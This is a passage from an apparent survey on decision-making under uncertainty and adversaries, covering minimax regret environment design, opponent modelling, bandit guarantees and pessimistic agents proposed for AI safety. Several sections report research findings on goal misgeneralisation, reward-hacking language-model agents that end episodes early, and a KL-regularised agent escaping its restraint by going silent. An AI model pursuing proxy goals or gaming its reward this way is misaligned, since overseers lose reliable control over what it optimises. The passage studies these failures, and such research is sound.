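Walling in the goal no longer helps the adversary, since both learners score zero and the difference is zero. A maze that both solve easily doesn't help it much either. It earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. An agent that finds the goal after M steps out of an allowed T scores 1 − 0.9M/T, so with a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist scores about 0.93 if it needs 20 steps and 0.64 if it needs 100. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary earns more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

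Dennis and colleagues give conditions under which minimax regret never fails where success was possible. Their Theorem 1 requires that

- every outcome is either a success, with a reward between S_min and S_max, or a failure, with a reward between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure;
- the spread within each class is smaller than the gap between them, so that S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min are both less than S_min − F_max;
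- at least one policy succeeds in every environment where any policy can succeed.

Under these conditions, a minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The policy in the third condition always has regret below the gap, because it only falls short of a better success or, where every policy fails, of a milder failure. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

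Two small examples show that maximin and expectimax lack this property. In the first, policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other, where no policy can succeed. Maximin chooses A to avoid losing one point, much as the trapped Pac-Man did. In the second example, policy A succeeds in all five environments, earning 75 in each. Five other policies each fail in a different environment, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. With equal weights, each of these five averages 80, so expectimax picks one of them even though it fails in one environment. The largest regret is 25 for A and 100 for the others, so minimax regret picks A.

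The theorem does not apply to Safe, Risky and Hedge because their payoffs do not divide into clear successes and failures, as its first two conditions require. By a second theorem, the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if training brings the three learners to an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist cannot gain even by changing their strategies together. Training may never reach such an equilibrium.

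The researchers tested the trained agents in human-designed mazes that no agent had seen. Each method produced five agents, and each agent had ten attempts per maze.

| Training environments | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score for the agent | 10% | 0% |
| Highest estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED agents did best by a wide margin, although they still failed in 82% of their attempts at the last maze. The exact percentages are uncertain because each depends on only five training runs. All three methods worked well in easy layouts with few walls. Training against the pure worst case did poorly again in a second test, in which an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers gradually increased the adversary's strength, and once at full strength, the score-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward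 to zero for the rest of training.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The third condition of Theorem 1 can fail, and then high regret no longer shows where an agent could improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a corridor that ends in a T, with the goal on the left in one version and on the right in the other. The agent cannot tell the versions apart, so the best it can do is guess at random. It earns 1 for turning the correct way and −1 otherwise, so guessing gives it an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in each version. In an ordinary maze, where the goal is worth at most 0.9, its regret is at most 0.9.

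An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep presenting the two T-shaped corridors, each half the time, although the agent has learned all it can from them. The agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. It still satisfies minimax regret, because its regret in those mazes is lower than the regret it cannot avoid in the corridors. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

A game with 64 levers shows how weak the minimax regret guarantee can become. One lever is correct and earns 1, and any other earns −1. In some rounds the agent sees which lever is correct. In the others it has to guess, and the payoffs are ten times larger. Guessing earns 10 × (1 − 63)/64, or about −9.7, on average, where an informed player would earn 10, so the unavoidable regret is about 19.7. An agent that sees the answer and still pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2, so it can ignore the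 answer every time and still satisfy minimax regret. In the experiment, the regret-trained agents had practised almost exclusively on rounds with a hidden answer, so they played more or less at random when they could see it.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, minimises the largest regret in stages. It first trains the agent against the environments with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those environments, removes those environments from the adversary's list and minimises the largest regret over the rest. The agent keeps its original guarantee and gets a better one in the remaining environments. In the lever game, the agent pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer. In a test with simulated robots, some environments required the robot to guess an arbitrary action and the others required it to walk. A two-legged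 robot trained by ReMiDi scored 344 at walking, compared with 126 under ordinary regret-based training, and a four-legged one scored 257, compared with −50.

The researchers designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also has to check whether a series of observations could have come from an environment on its earlier lists, which is easy in a small grid but may be impractical elsewhere.

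### Rare environments that reveal a wrong goal

The methods so far assume that the agent learns the goal its designer rewards. An agent can instead learn a proxy goal that earned the same rewards during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent then competently pursues the proxy in a situation where the two goals differ. In an example from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to run to that corner looks successful until the cheese is placed elsewhere.

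Average-case training can leave this mistake in place. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of practice mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if any policy within 0.01 of it is acceptable, so is this mouse. The mouse may then earn nothing in a deployment where the cheese is never in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result in their first theorem: if the share of practice environments that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy.

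Minimax regret rules out that mouse, because its regret is 1 in any maze where it runs past reachable cheese. The second theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of zero has a regret of at most 0.01 in each maze, and so also in any mixture of mazes it might meet later. The proof requires that the reward is correct in the rare mazes and that the adversary can present those mazes, so the guarantee does not cover situations that the simulator cannot produce.

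The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of training environments that separated the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on random environments pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese world, every regret-based method tested kept agents on the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest method, which edited existing mazes to create new ones and used the best possible score in each, kept agents on the intended goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

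### Estimating regret

That result relied on a program that solved every maze exactly. Most designers do not know the best possible score in an environment, so they have to estimate it. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score as the estimate, so it underestimates regret wherever the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues tried replacing the antagonist with whichever member of a group of agents was doing best. These versions did worse than the original, possibly because the adversary no longer had a fixed partner to cooperate with.

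Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an estimate of regret that needs no solver: the highest score that training has produced in an environment minus the agent's current average. It failed in their most complex world, where the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary practice environments had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Rare ones had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. Because chests were scarce in the rare environments, agents were unlikely to reach a high score there by chance, so the estimated best score was too low and the regret seemed small. The adversary therefore passed over the environments that would have corrected the agent. The maze-editing method, which had been the strongest with exact regret, did worse than random practice with this estimate.

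Luck can instead make the estimated regret too high. Suppose a door opens half the time whatever the agent does, and an open door is worth 1 point. Every policy averages 0.5 points, so true regret is zero. If the antagonist gets four attempts, at least one will succeed 15 times out of 16, so its best score will average about 0.94. Subtracting the agent's average of 0.5 gives an estimated regret of about 0.44. The adversary then has an incentive to keep presenting this environment, even though there is nothing to learn in it.

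Beukman and colleagues think stagnation has been rare partly because current methods measure regret badly, and they expect stagnation to matter more as the measurements improve.

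## Learning what kind of opponent one faces

An agent that meets the same opponent many times can compare its predictions with what the opponent does and revise its model. If a ghost turned away from Pac-Man half the time, a program that counted the turns would soon stop assuming that capture was certain. This kind of learning can fail if the agent never reaches the situations that would prove its model wrong, or if the model cannot represent what the opponent is doing, however much data the agent collects.

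### A friend, a foe or chance

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a small test of this ability. The agent starts in a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room a friend places the reward, in the red room a foe does, and in the white room it is placed at random. The friend and the foe predict the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. The friend then puts the reward in the box the agent is more likely to open, and the foe puts it in the other.

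The best policy is different in each room. Suppose that in the white room one box holds the reward 60% of the time. Once the friend and the foe have learned the agent's habits, it finds the reward this often:

| Policy | Friend | Chance | Foe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the same box | 100% | 60% or 40% | 0% |
| Open either box at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent should pick any box and stick to it when it faces a friend, find the better box when it faces chance, and randomise when it faces a foe. Randomising is the worst-case policy, and an agent that always randomised would lose half of what a friend offers.

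Randomising is the best response to the foe only if the agent cannot remember its own choices. The foe predicts the agent's next choice with a fixed rule that gives the most weight to the latest one, so after the agent opens box 1, the foe expects box 1 again and puts the reward in box 2. An agent that alternates between the boxes will therefore find the reward every time after the first.

Leike and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. They trained each 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns probabilities for its moves, came close to the best memoryless policy in all three rooms. Rainbow did well in the friend's room and, in most runs, in the room governed by chance. In the foe's room, it learned to walk into a wall until one of the random moves that its training method inserts carried it left or right.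 This worked while random moves were frequent, but the policy did badly by the end, when they made up only 1% of moves.

The researchers trained the algorithms separately in each room, so no agent had to work out which kind of room it was in. The results show that one algorithm can learn all three policies, but not that a trained agent can tell a friend from a foe.

In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) studied the foe in more detail, using a simplified version where one box is worth 50 points and the other −50. A standard learner, which treats its opponent as part of a fixed environment, ended at about −20 per round, which corresponds to finding the reward 30% of the time, worse than chance. A learner that predicted the foe's next move from its recent ones ended at about 0. A third learner, which assumed that the foe was itself learning from the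 agent's moves, reached about 40, or 90% correct. It assumed a different learning rule from the one the foe used, but this error rarely changed which box was the better choice.

Researchers call this kind of modelling level-k reasoning. A level-1 player predicts its opponent from the opponent's habits, a level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1, and so on. In the same experiments, a level-3 learner exploited a level-2 opponent but failed against a level-1 opponent, because it overestimated that opponent's sophistication. Gallego and colleagues corrected this by having the learner consider both opponent types and update their probabilities after each move. The learner came to assign most of the probability to the correct type.

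### Language models in the same rooms

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran four language models through a text version of the friend-or-foe rooms for 100 episodes each. They estimate the maximum average score at about 40. The last column is a rough calculation. The spread of the scores is consistent with episodes ending at about 46 points when the model opens the right box and about −4 when it does not.

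| Model | Average reward | Implied share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3 | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 27.7 | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 38.4 | 85% |

Çağatan and Zhao describe this as strong performance overall, but it is weak evidence that the models can recognise an opponent. The prompt gave only the map, the agent's symbol, the legal moves and the last four steps, with no description of the task. If an episode lasts about four steps, as the scores suggest, a model could hardly see how earlier episodes had ended, so it had little chance to learn who was placing the reward. The paper also gives one average for all three rooms. A model that always opened the same box could score very well with the friend and very badly with the foe, and the average would not show it.

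### Friendliness as a reaction to the agent's strategy

In the two-box rooms, the designers decided who was a friend. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposes a definition that an agent could apply to data. An environment is friendly if it reacts to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, in a way that raises the agent's payoff. It is hostile if its reaction lowers the payoff, and indifferent if it does not react.

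Let z be the environment's move, such as the box that gets the reward, and let Q(z) be the probability of that move if the environment ignores the agent. Let U(z) be the agent's expected payoff if the environment plays z and the agent follows its strategy. The environment then plays z with probability

P(z) = Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)) / N

where N makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures the environment's attitude. At zero the environment is indifferent, above zero it is friendly, and below zero it is hostile. The further β is from zero, the more strongly the environment reacts.

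Ortega and Legg illustrate this with two arms, of which the first holds the reward 40% of the time and the second 60% if the environment does not react. One agent tosses a coin in each of 1,000 rounds. Another pulls each arm exactly 500 times in a fixed order. Both agents pull each arm about equally often, yet the formula gives them different success rates:

| Environment | Coin toss | Fixed order |
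|---|---|---|
| Friendly, β = 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Indifferent, β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Hostile, β = −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile, β = −2 | 50% | 13% |

This suggests a statistical test. In an indifferent environment, once we know which arm the agent pulled, knowing its strategy doesn't help us infer where the reward was. If it does help, the environment must have information about the strategy, perhaps from earlier rounds.

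An agent that tosses a coin cannot run this test, because it finds the reward on 40% of its pulls of the first arm and 60% of its pulls of the second in all four environments. If it randomises to guard against a hostile environment, it will never discover that the environment is friendly. To find out, it has to be predictable for a while. If it pulls the second arm 20 times in a row and the environment reacts at once, it can expect about 16 rewards in the friendly environment, 12 in the indifferent one, 7 in the hostile one and 3 in the very hostile one, compared with 10 in each if it tossed a coin for every pull.

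Mild hostility need not change the agent's behaviour. At β = −0.3, always pulling the second arm still succeeds 53% of the time, which is better than tossing a coin. But friendliness can change which arm is best. Ortega and Legg simulated four arms. In an indifferent environment, the best choice was the arm with the highest average payoff, which also had the least variable payoff. As the environment became friendlier, the best choice shifted to arms with more variable payoffs, because a helper with limited influence can raise those payoffs more.

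The definition describes a single round. To estimate β over many rounds, the agent has to assume something about how stable the environment's attitude is. If it assumes the attitude never changes, it will be wrong about an opponent who starts out friendly and later turns hostile.

### What bandit algorithms guarantee

Repeatedly choosing between boxes is a small case of the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, an adversary sets every arm's rewards for all rounds before play begins. In this field, regret is the total reward the best single arm would have earned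 over all rounds, minus the agent's total.

The algorithm UCB1 assumes chance. After trying each arm once, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has pulled that arm. The second term is large for arms with little data, so the algorithm keeps trying them until they are clearly worse. If an arm pays Δ less per round than the best arm, the regret it causes grows only in proportion to ln T / Δ.

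UCB1 makes no random choices, so an adversary can work out every pull in advance and, in each round, reward every arm except the one UCB1 will choose. UCB1 then earns nothing, while with ten arms the best one gives a reward in at least nine tenths of the rounds.

Exp3, an algorithm published by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire in 2002, is designed for rewards chosen by an adversary. It picks arms at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have done well, and keeps expected regret within a constant multiple of √(KT ln K) for K arms and T rounds. Its guarantee is no better when the rewards are random, so an agent that uses it in a harmless environment may explore far more than it needs to.

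"Best of both worlds" algorithms do nearly as well as a specialist algorithm whether rewards come from chance or from an adversary. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) designed one that starts by assuming chance, tests whether the rewards fit that assumption, and switches permanently to an adversarial method if they do not. Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, uses the same rule in both cases, without a test. It estimates how far each arm has fallen behind and pulls it with a probability that shrinks with the square of that distance. When rewards come from chance, an arm that is worse by Δ per round is about Δt behind after t rounds, and the algorithm pulls it with a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). Each pull loses Δ, so the expected loss in round t is about 1/(Δt). Over T rounds, these losses add up to about ln T / Δ, the same growth as for UCB1. Against an adversary, the rule keeps regret within a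 constant multiple of √(KT), which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The table compares these expressions for ten arms, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and each of the others. It leaves out constant factors, so the values show orders of magnitude, not predicted losses.

| Algorithm | Rewards from chance | Rewards from an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1,200 | 900,000 |
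| Exp3 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Tsallis-INF | 1,200 | 3,200 |

Over 100 million rounds, the 1,200 figure would rise only to about 1,700, while the 3,200 figure would rise to about 32,000. The guarantees require rewards within a known range, and the original proof for Tsallis-INF in the chance case also requires a single best arm. Tsallis-INF does well in both kinds of environment without identifying which one it is in.

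### Where the guarantees stop

Ortega and Legg note that best-of-both-worlds algorithms leave out the friendly case. The definition of regret these algorithms use doesn't count what the agent loses there. Suppose an agent in the friend's room chooses a box by coin toss for 1,000 rounds. Each box will have held the reward about 500 times, and the agent will have found it about 500 times, so its regret is close to zero. If the agent had stuck to one box, the friend would have learned to put the reward there, and the agent would have found it nearly every time.

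Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the standard definition of regret is inadequate when the opponent adapts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret, which compares the agent's total reward with what it would have earned if it had played differently and the opponent had reacted to that. They proved that against an opponent with unlimited memory, no algorithm can stop policy regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Such an opponent might withhold every later reward because of the agent's first choice, and the agent cannot know in advance which choice would trigger this.

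Long-horizon problems have this structure even without a vindictive opponent. A bandit agent starts each round afresh, but a robot that falls down the stairs cannot return to the top and try another route. If every complete policy is treated as an arm, a maze with 20 squares and four moves per square has 4²⁰ arms, or about 1.1 trillion, and the bound √(KT) is smaller than T only once T exceeds that number.

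In 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that best-of-both-worlds methods had no counterpart in general reinforcement learning. Jin and Luo (2020) and later researchers have since extended them to problems with several steps. In that work, the problem restarts after a fixed number of steps, and the adversary can change the rewards but not the effects of the agent's moves. Those results do not cover a ghost that blocks a corridor, because blocking it changes the effects of the agent's moves.

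### Evidence the agent never collects

An agent can keep a wrong model because acting on it prevents the agent from seeing evidence against it. The trapped Pac-Man, for instance, dies before the second ghost has a chance to turn away. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named the general situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit everything the player sees but may be wrong about what would follow from actions the player never takes.

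Suppose an agent can choose Safe, which gives 3 points without any move by the opponent, or Risky, which gives 0 if the opponent is hostile and 12 if it is friendly. The agent thinks the opponent is hostile with probability 0.9. In a single game Risky gives 1.2 points on average, so the agent chooses Safe and learns nothing about the opponent. If it will play n games with the same opponent, trying Risky in the first game loses 3 points with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the trial shows that the opponent is friendly, and the agent gets 9 more points in every game than Safe would give. The trial gains 0.9n − 2.7 points on average, so the agent should make it if there are more than three games. An agent that is certain the opponent is hostile will not try Risky even if there are a million games, and neither will one that plans each game separately.

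Random exploration does not always solve this. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The models lost a point for each step, and reaching either the water or the goal ended the episode. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, and they learned to head for it because entering the water ended the episode with fewer penalties than wandering about. A training method that assessed individual steps produced the same pattern. Only one run, with the largest model, came close to the maximum score. These models misread the map rather than an opponent, but they ended their episodes early for much the same reason as Pac-Man.

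### When no candidate fits

More exploration does not help if none of the agent's candidate models can represent what it finds. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to trust a business partner or guard against him. He cheats on 20% of the days when the agent trusts him and on 60% of the days when it guards, because he resents being watched. Guarding always earns 2 points. Trusting earns 10 if the partner is honest and −10 if he cheats, so its true expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The agent considers only models in which the partner cheats at a fixed rate θ, whatever the agent does.

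An agent that always guards will see cheating on 60% of days and conclude that θ is 0.6. Trusting then appears to be worth 10 − 20 × 0.6 = −2, so the agent continues to guard. Suppose the designer then makes it trust on a random 10% of days. The overall rate of cheating falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, and trusting still appears to be worth less than guarding. The agent will come to prefer trusting only if it trusts on more than half of all days. Its partner cheats less often on the days it trusts, but the agent cannot learn from this because its models don't allow the partner's behaviour to depend on its own.

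Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such learning can settle. They measure how badly a model θ fits by

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) · Σ P(y | a) · ln [ P(y | a) / P_θ(y | a) ]

Here σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a, P(y | a) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and P_θ(y | a) is the probability according to the model. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent believes only in models with the smallest K and plays the best strategy given that belief. The smallest K is zero if the true model is among the candidates. Otherwise, the agent settles on the candidate with the smallest K, which depends on the agent's own behaviour. In one equilibrium of the business example, the agent always guards and earns 2. In another, it always trusts and earns 6, and in a third, it trusts on exactly half of the days. Esponda and Pouzo show that if behaviour settles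 down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may also keep changing for ever.

*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) reports a similar failure in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. The opponent played tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move. A learner without memory could model the opponent only as cooperating at a fixed rate, and against such an opponent defecting always saves a point. The learner therefore defected, the opponent copied it, and both lost 2 points per round. A learner that could remember the previous round learned to cooperate.

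An agent can sometimes detect that all its candidate models are wrong by checking how well the best one fits the data, instead of only comparing them with each other. In the business example, the agent would trust on about 100 of 1,000 days. The fitted model predicts cheating on 56 of those days, but the agent would see cheating on about 20. A gap that large is almost impossible by chance. The check does not identify the missing model, and an agent that never trusts has no such days to check.

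### Opponents that teach a false pattern

An opponent who knows that an agent is learning can choose what the agent learns. Suppose a seller delivers 20 orders of $100 each, losing $5 on each one, while the buyer's program makes $50 on each. The program estimates the seller's reliability by Laplace's rule, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 21/22, or about 95%. It then considers a $5,000 order that would gain $2,500 if the goods arrive and lose the full $5,000 if they don't. By its estimate, the expected gain is about $2,160, so it places the order. The seller keeps the $5,000 and delivers nothing, having lost $100 on the first 20 orders to build a good record.

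The program had accurate data but wrongly assumed that the seller's honesty did not depend on the size of the order. If it had never staked more than the $1,000 profit from the earlier orders, the fraud could not have left it worse off overall. Safe exploitation in poker similarly risks only what the opponent has given away.

Forgetting old data helps the agent correct its predictions but also makes the agent easier to mislead. Gallego and colleagues had one learner give each move 0.8 times the weight of the move after it. After a long run of one move, this learner needs to see four rounds of another before it predicts the new one. A learner that weights 1,000 past rounds equally would need more than 1,000 rounds, and an opponent could exploit it the whole time. But an opponent can make the forgetful learner expect a new false pattern in four rounds. The foe with the two boxes forgets in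 the same way, which is why an agent that alternates can beat it.

A recent revision of the paper includes LOQA, a program that plans how its own moves will change what its opponent learns. They played Chicken, in which a player who gives way to one who does not gets −2, and the other gets 1. Each gets 0 if both give way and −4 if neither does. Against simple learners, LOQA held out until they gave way. A level-2 learner predicted that LOQA would give way, but LOQA never did, and both were stuck at −4. A learner that weighed several types of opponent correctly predicted that LOQA would not give way, so it gave way itself and took the −2. That was the best reply available, but it also gave LOQA its highest payoff, so in this game an accurate model of the opponent reduced the learner's loss without preventing it.

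### Agents that model each other

When both agents are learning, each agent's set of candidate opponents has to include a learner like the other. Two identical level-k agents cannot meet this condition. An agent that considers opponents up to level 2 is itself at level 3, so neither agent is among the other's candidate opponents.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players learn to predict the course of play accurately if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this positive probability a grain of truth. Under the same condition, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

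Even a tiny initial probability on the true model is enough to limit how far a Bayesian agent's forecasts can fall behind that model's. Let w be that probability. The agent's overall forecast gives any sequence of events at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score can therefore be at most ln(1/w) below the true model's, however long the game lasts. If w is one in a million, the limit is 13.8. If w is zero, there is no such limit.

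A list of strategies that satisfies the condition is hard to find, because it has to contain the best response to every reasonable belief over the strategies on it, and best responses tend to be more complicated than the strategies they respond to. If the list contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, a program in general cannot carry out the best response to a belief spread over all of them. When two agents reason this way, each agent's strategy is therefore again missing from the other's list.

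*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) gives a general solution that builds on 2016 work by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. The solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. The paper uses this oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs converge as Kalai and Lehrer described.

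If the players do not know the game, beliefs with a grain of truth are not enough, because a player can still avoid the actions it would learn from. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, where each agent picks a model at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that such agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine when it has reached the final answer. The theorem shows that consistent beliefs of this kind exist, but not that anyone can run such an agent exactly. The equilibrium also may not be a good one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who always defect, and correctly expect each other to, are in equilibrium.

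## Pessimism as a safety measure

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, build worst-case reasoning into agents on purpose. They worry most about irreversible mistakes. A designer can forbid every disaster she thinks of, but a capable agent in a complicated environment may cause one she didn't foresee. An agent that expects the worst from anything new might avoid such disasters without the designer having to list them.

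### Planning for the worst of the likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions and the history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. Call this set M_β. The agent then follows the policy

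π_β = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A robust Markov decision process also plans for the worst model in a set, but there the designer fixes the set, while here it follows from the agent's beliefs.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and can keep the current software, patch it or rewrite it. In model A, every change helps. In model B, a rewrite introduces faults. In model C, any change permanently shuts down the servers. For simplicity, each action counts as a whole policy.

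| Action | Model A, 60% | Model B, 30% | Model C, 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.63 |

With β = 0.5, the set contains only model A, and the agent rewrites the software, as an average-case agent would. With β = 0.8, the set contains A and B, and the agent chooses the patch, which has the highest of the worst-case values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. With β = 0.95, the set contains all three models, and the agent keeps the old software. Once model C is in the set, the agent gives it as much weight as model A, although C has a probability of 10% and A has 60%.

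The most pessimistic of these agents would never find out whether model C is true, because keeping the software does not test it. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a human or a trusted program that can choose an action for the agent. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and calculates the value X of acting like that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds its own worst-case value Y plus a random positive number Z, or if Y is 0.

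Suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that the mentor would apply the patch, and that Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Y is 0.5. If the agent draws model A, X is 0.7 and it defers with a probability of 10%. If it draws B, the probability is 5%, and if it draws C, it does not defer. Overall, it defers 7.5% of the time. Once the mentor applies the patch and the servers stay up, the agent can discard model C. The worst-case value of patching is then 0.6, so the agent will apply patches itself.

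### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, while the agent, in the long run, chooses heads more than half the time.

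Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. It requires the agent's list to contain every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and a program must be able to recognise E within similar limits. Let μ_E be a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever, and let w(μ_E) be its initial probability. The chance that the agent will ever be the one to cause E for the first time is then at most

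(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof relies on μ_E and the true model making the same predictions until E happens, so no observation can lower the probability of μ_E relative to that of the true model. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will prefer an action with a worst-case value above 0. If there is none, Y is 0 and the agent defers to the mentor.

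Nobody has to describe E in advance or know that it is bad. If no one has ever deleted the company's backups, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will have a model in which deleting them ends all reward. However, the agent may need to be very pessimistic. If w(μ_E) is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 0.99999. A common kind of prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program, so if E takes 20 extra bits to describe, μ_E is about a million times less probable than the true model. Letting the mentor act alone at first, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, can raise the probability of the true model but does not change this ratio.

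### Pessimism about what a person would do

Later work applies the same idea to imitation. Developers often train language models to earn rewards while penalising them for straying from a base model that imitates people. The penalty, KL divergence, measures how much evidence the agent's choices give, on average, that they did not come from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to restrain the agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitator. In a new situation, such an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour that no human would show, and a reward-seeking agent can choose that behaviour. They prove that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only a small penalty, however safely the humans behaved.

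Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit on the total penalty for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the agent with the looser limit in 89% of cases. The researchers say that both the model and its training were too weak to confirm the theorem directly.

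Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. Suppose one plausible model of a person gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, giving 50%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help with the remaining 20% probability. If the set of plausible models contains the true one, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given penalty of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

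### Infra-Bayesianism

Both of these designs require the agent's list of models to include a true one. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for environments too complex to meet that requirement, for example because they contain other agents as complicated as the learner. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

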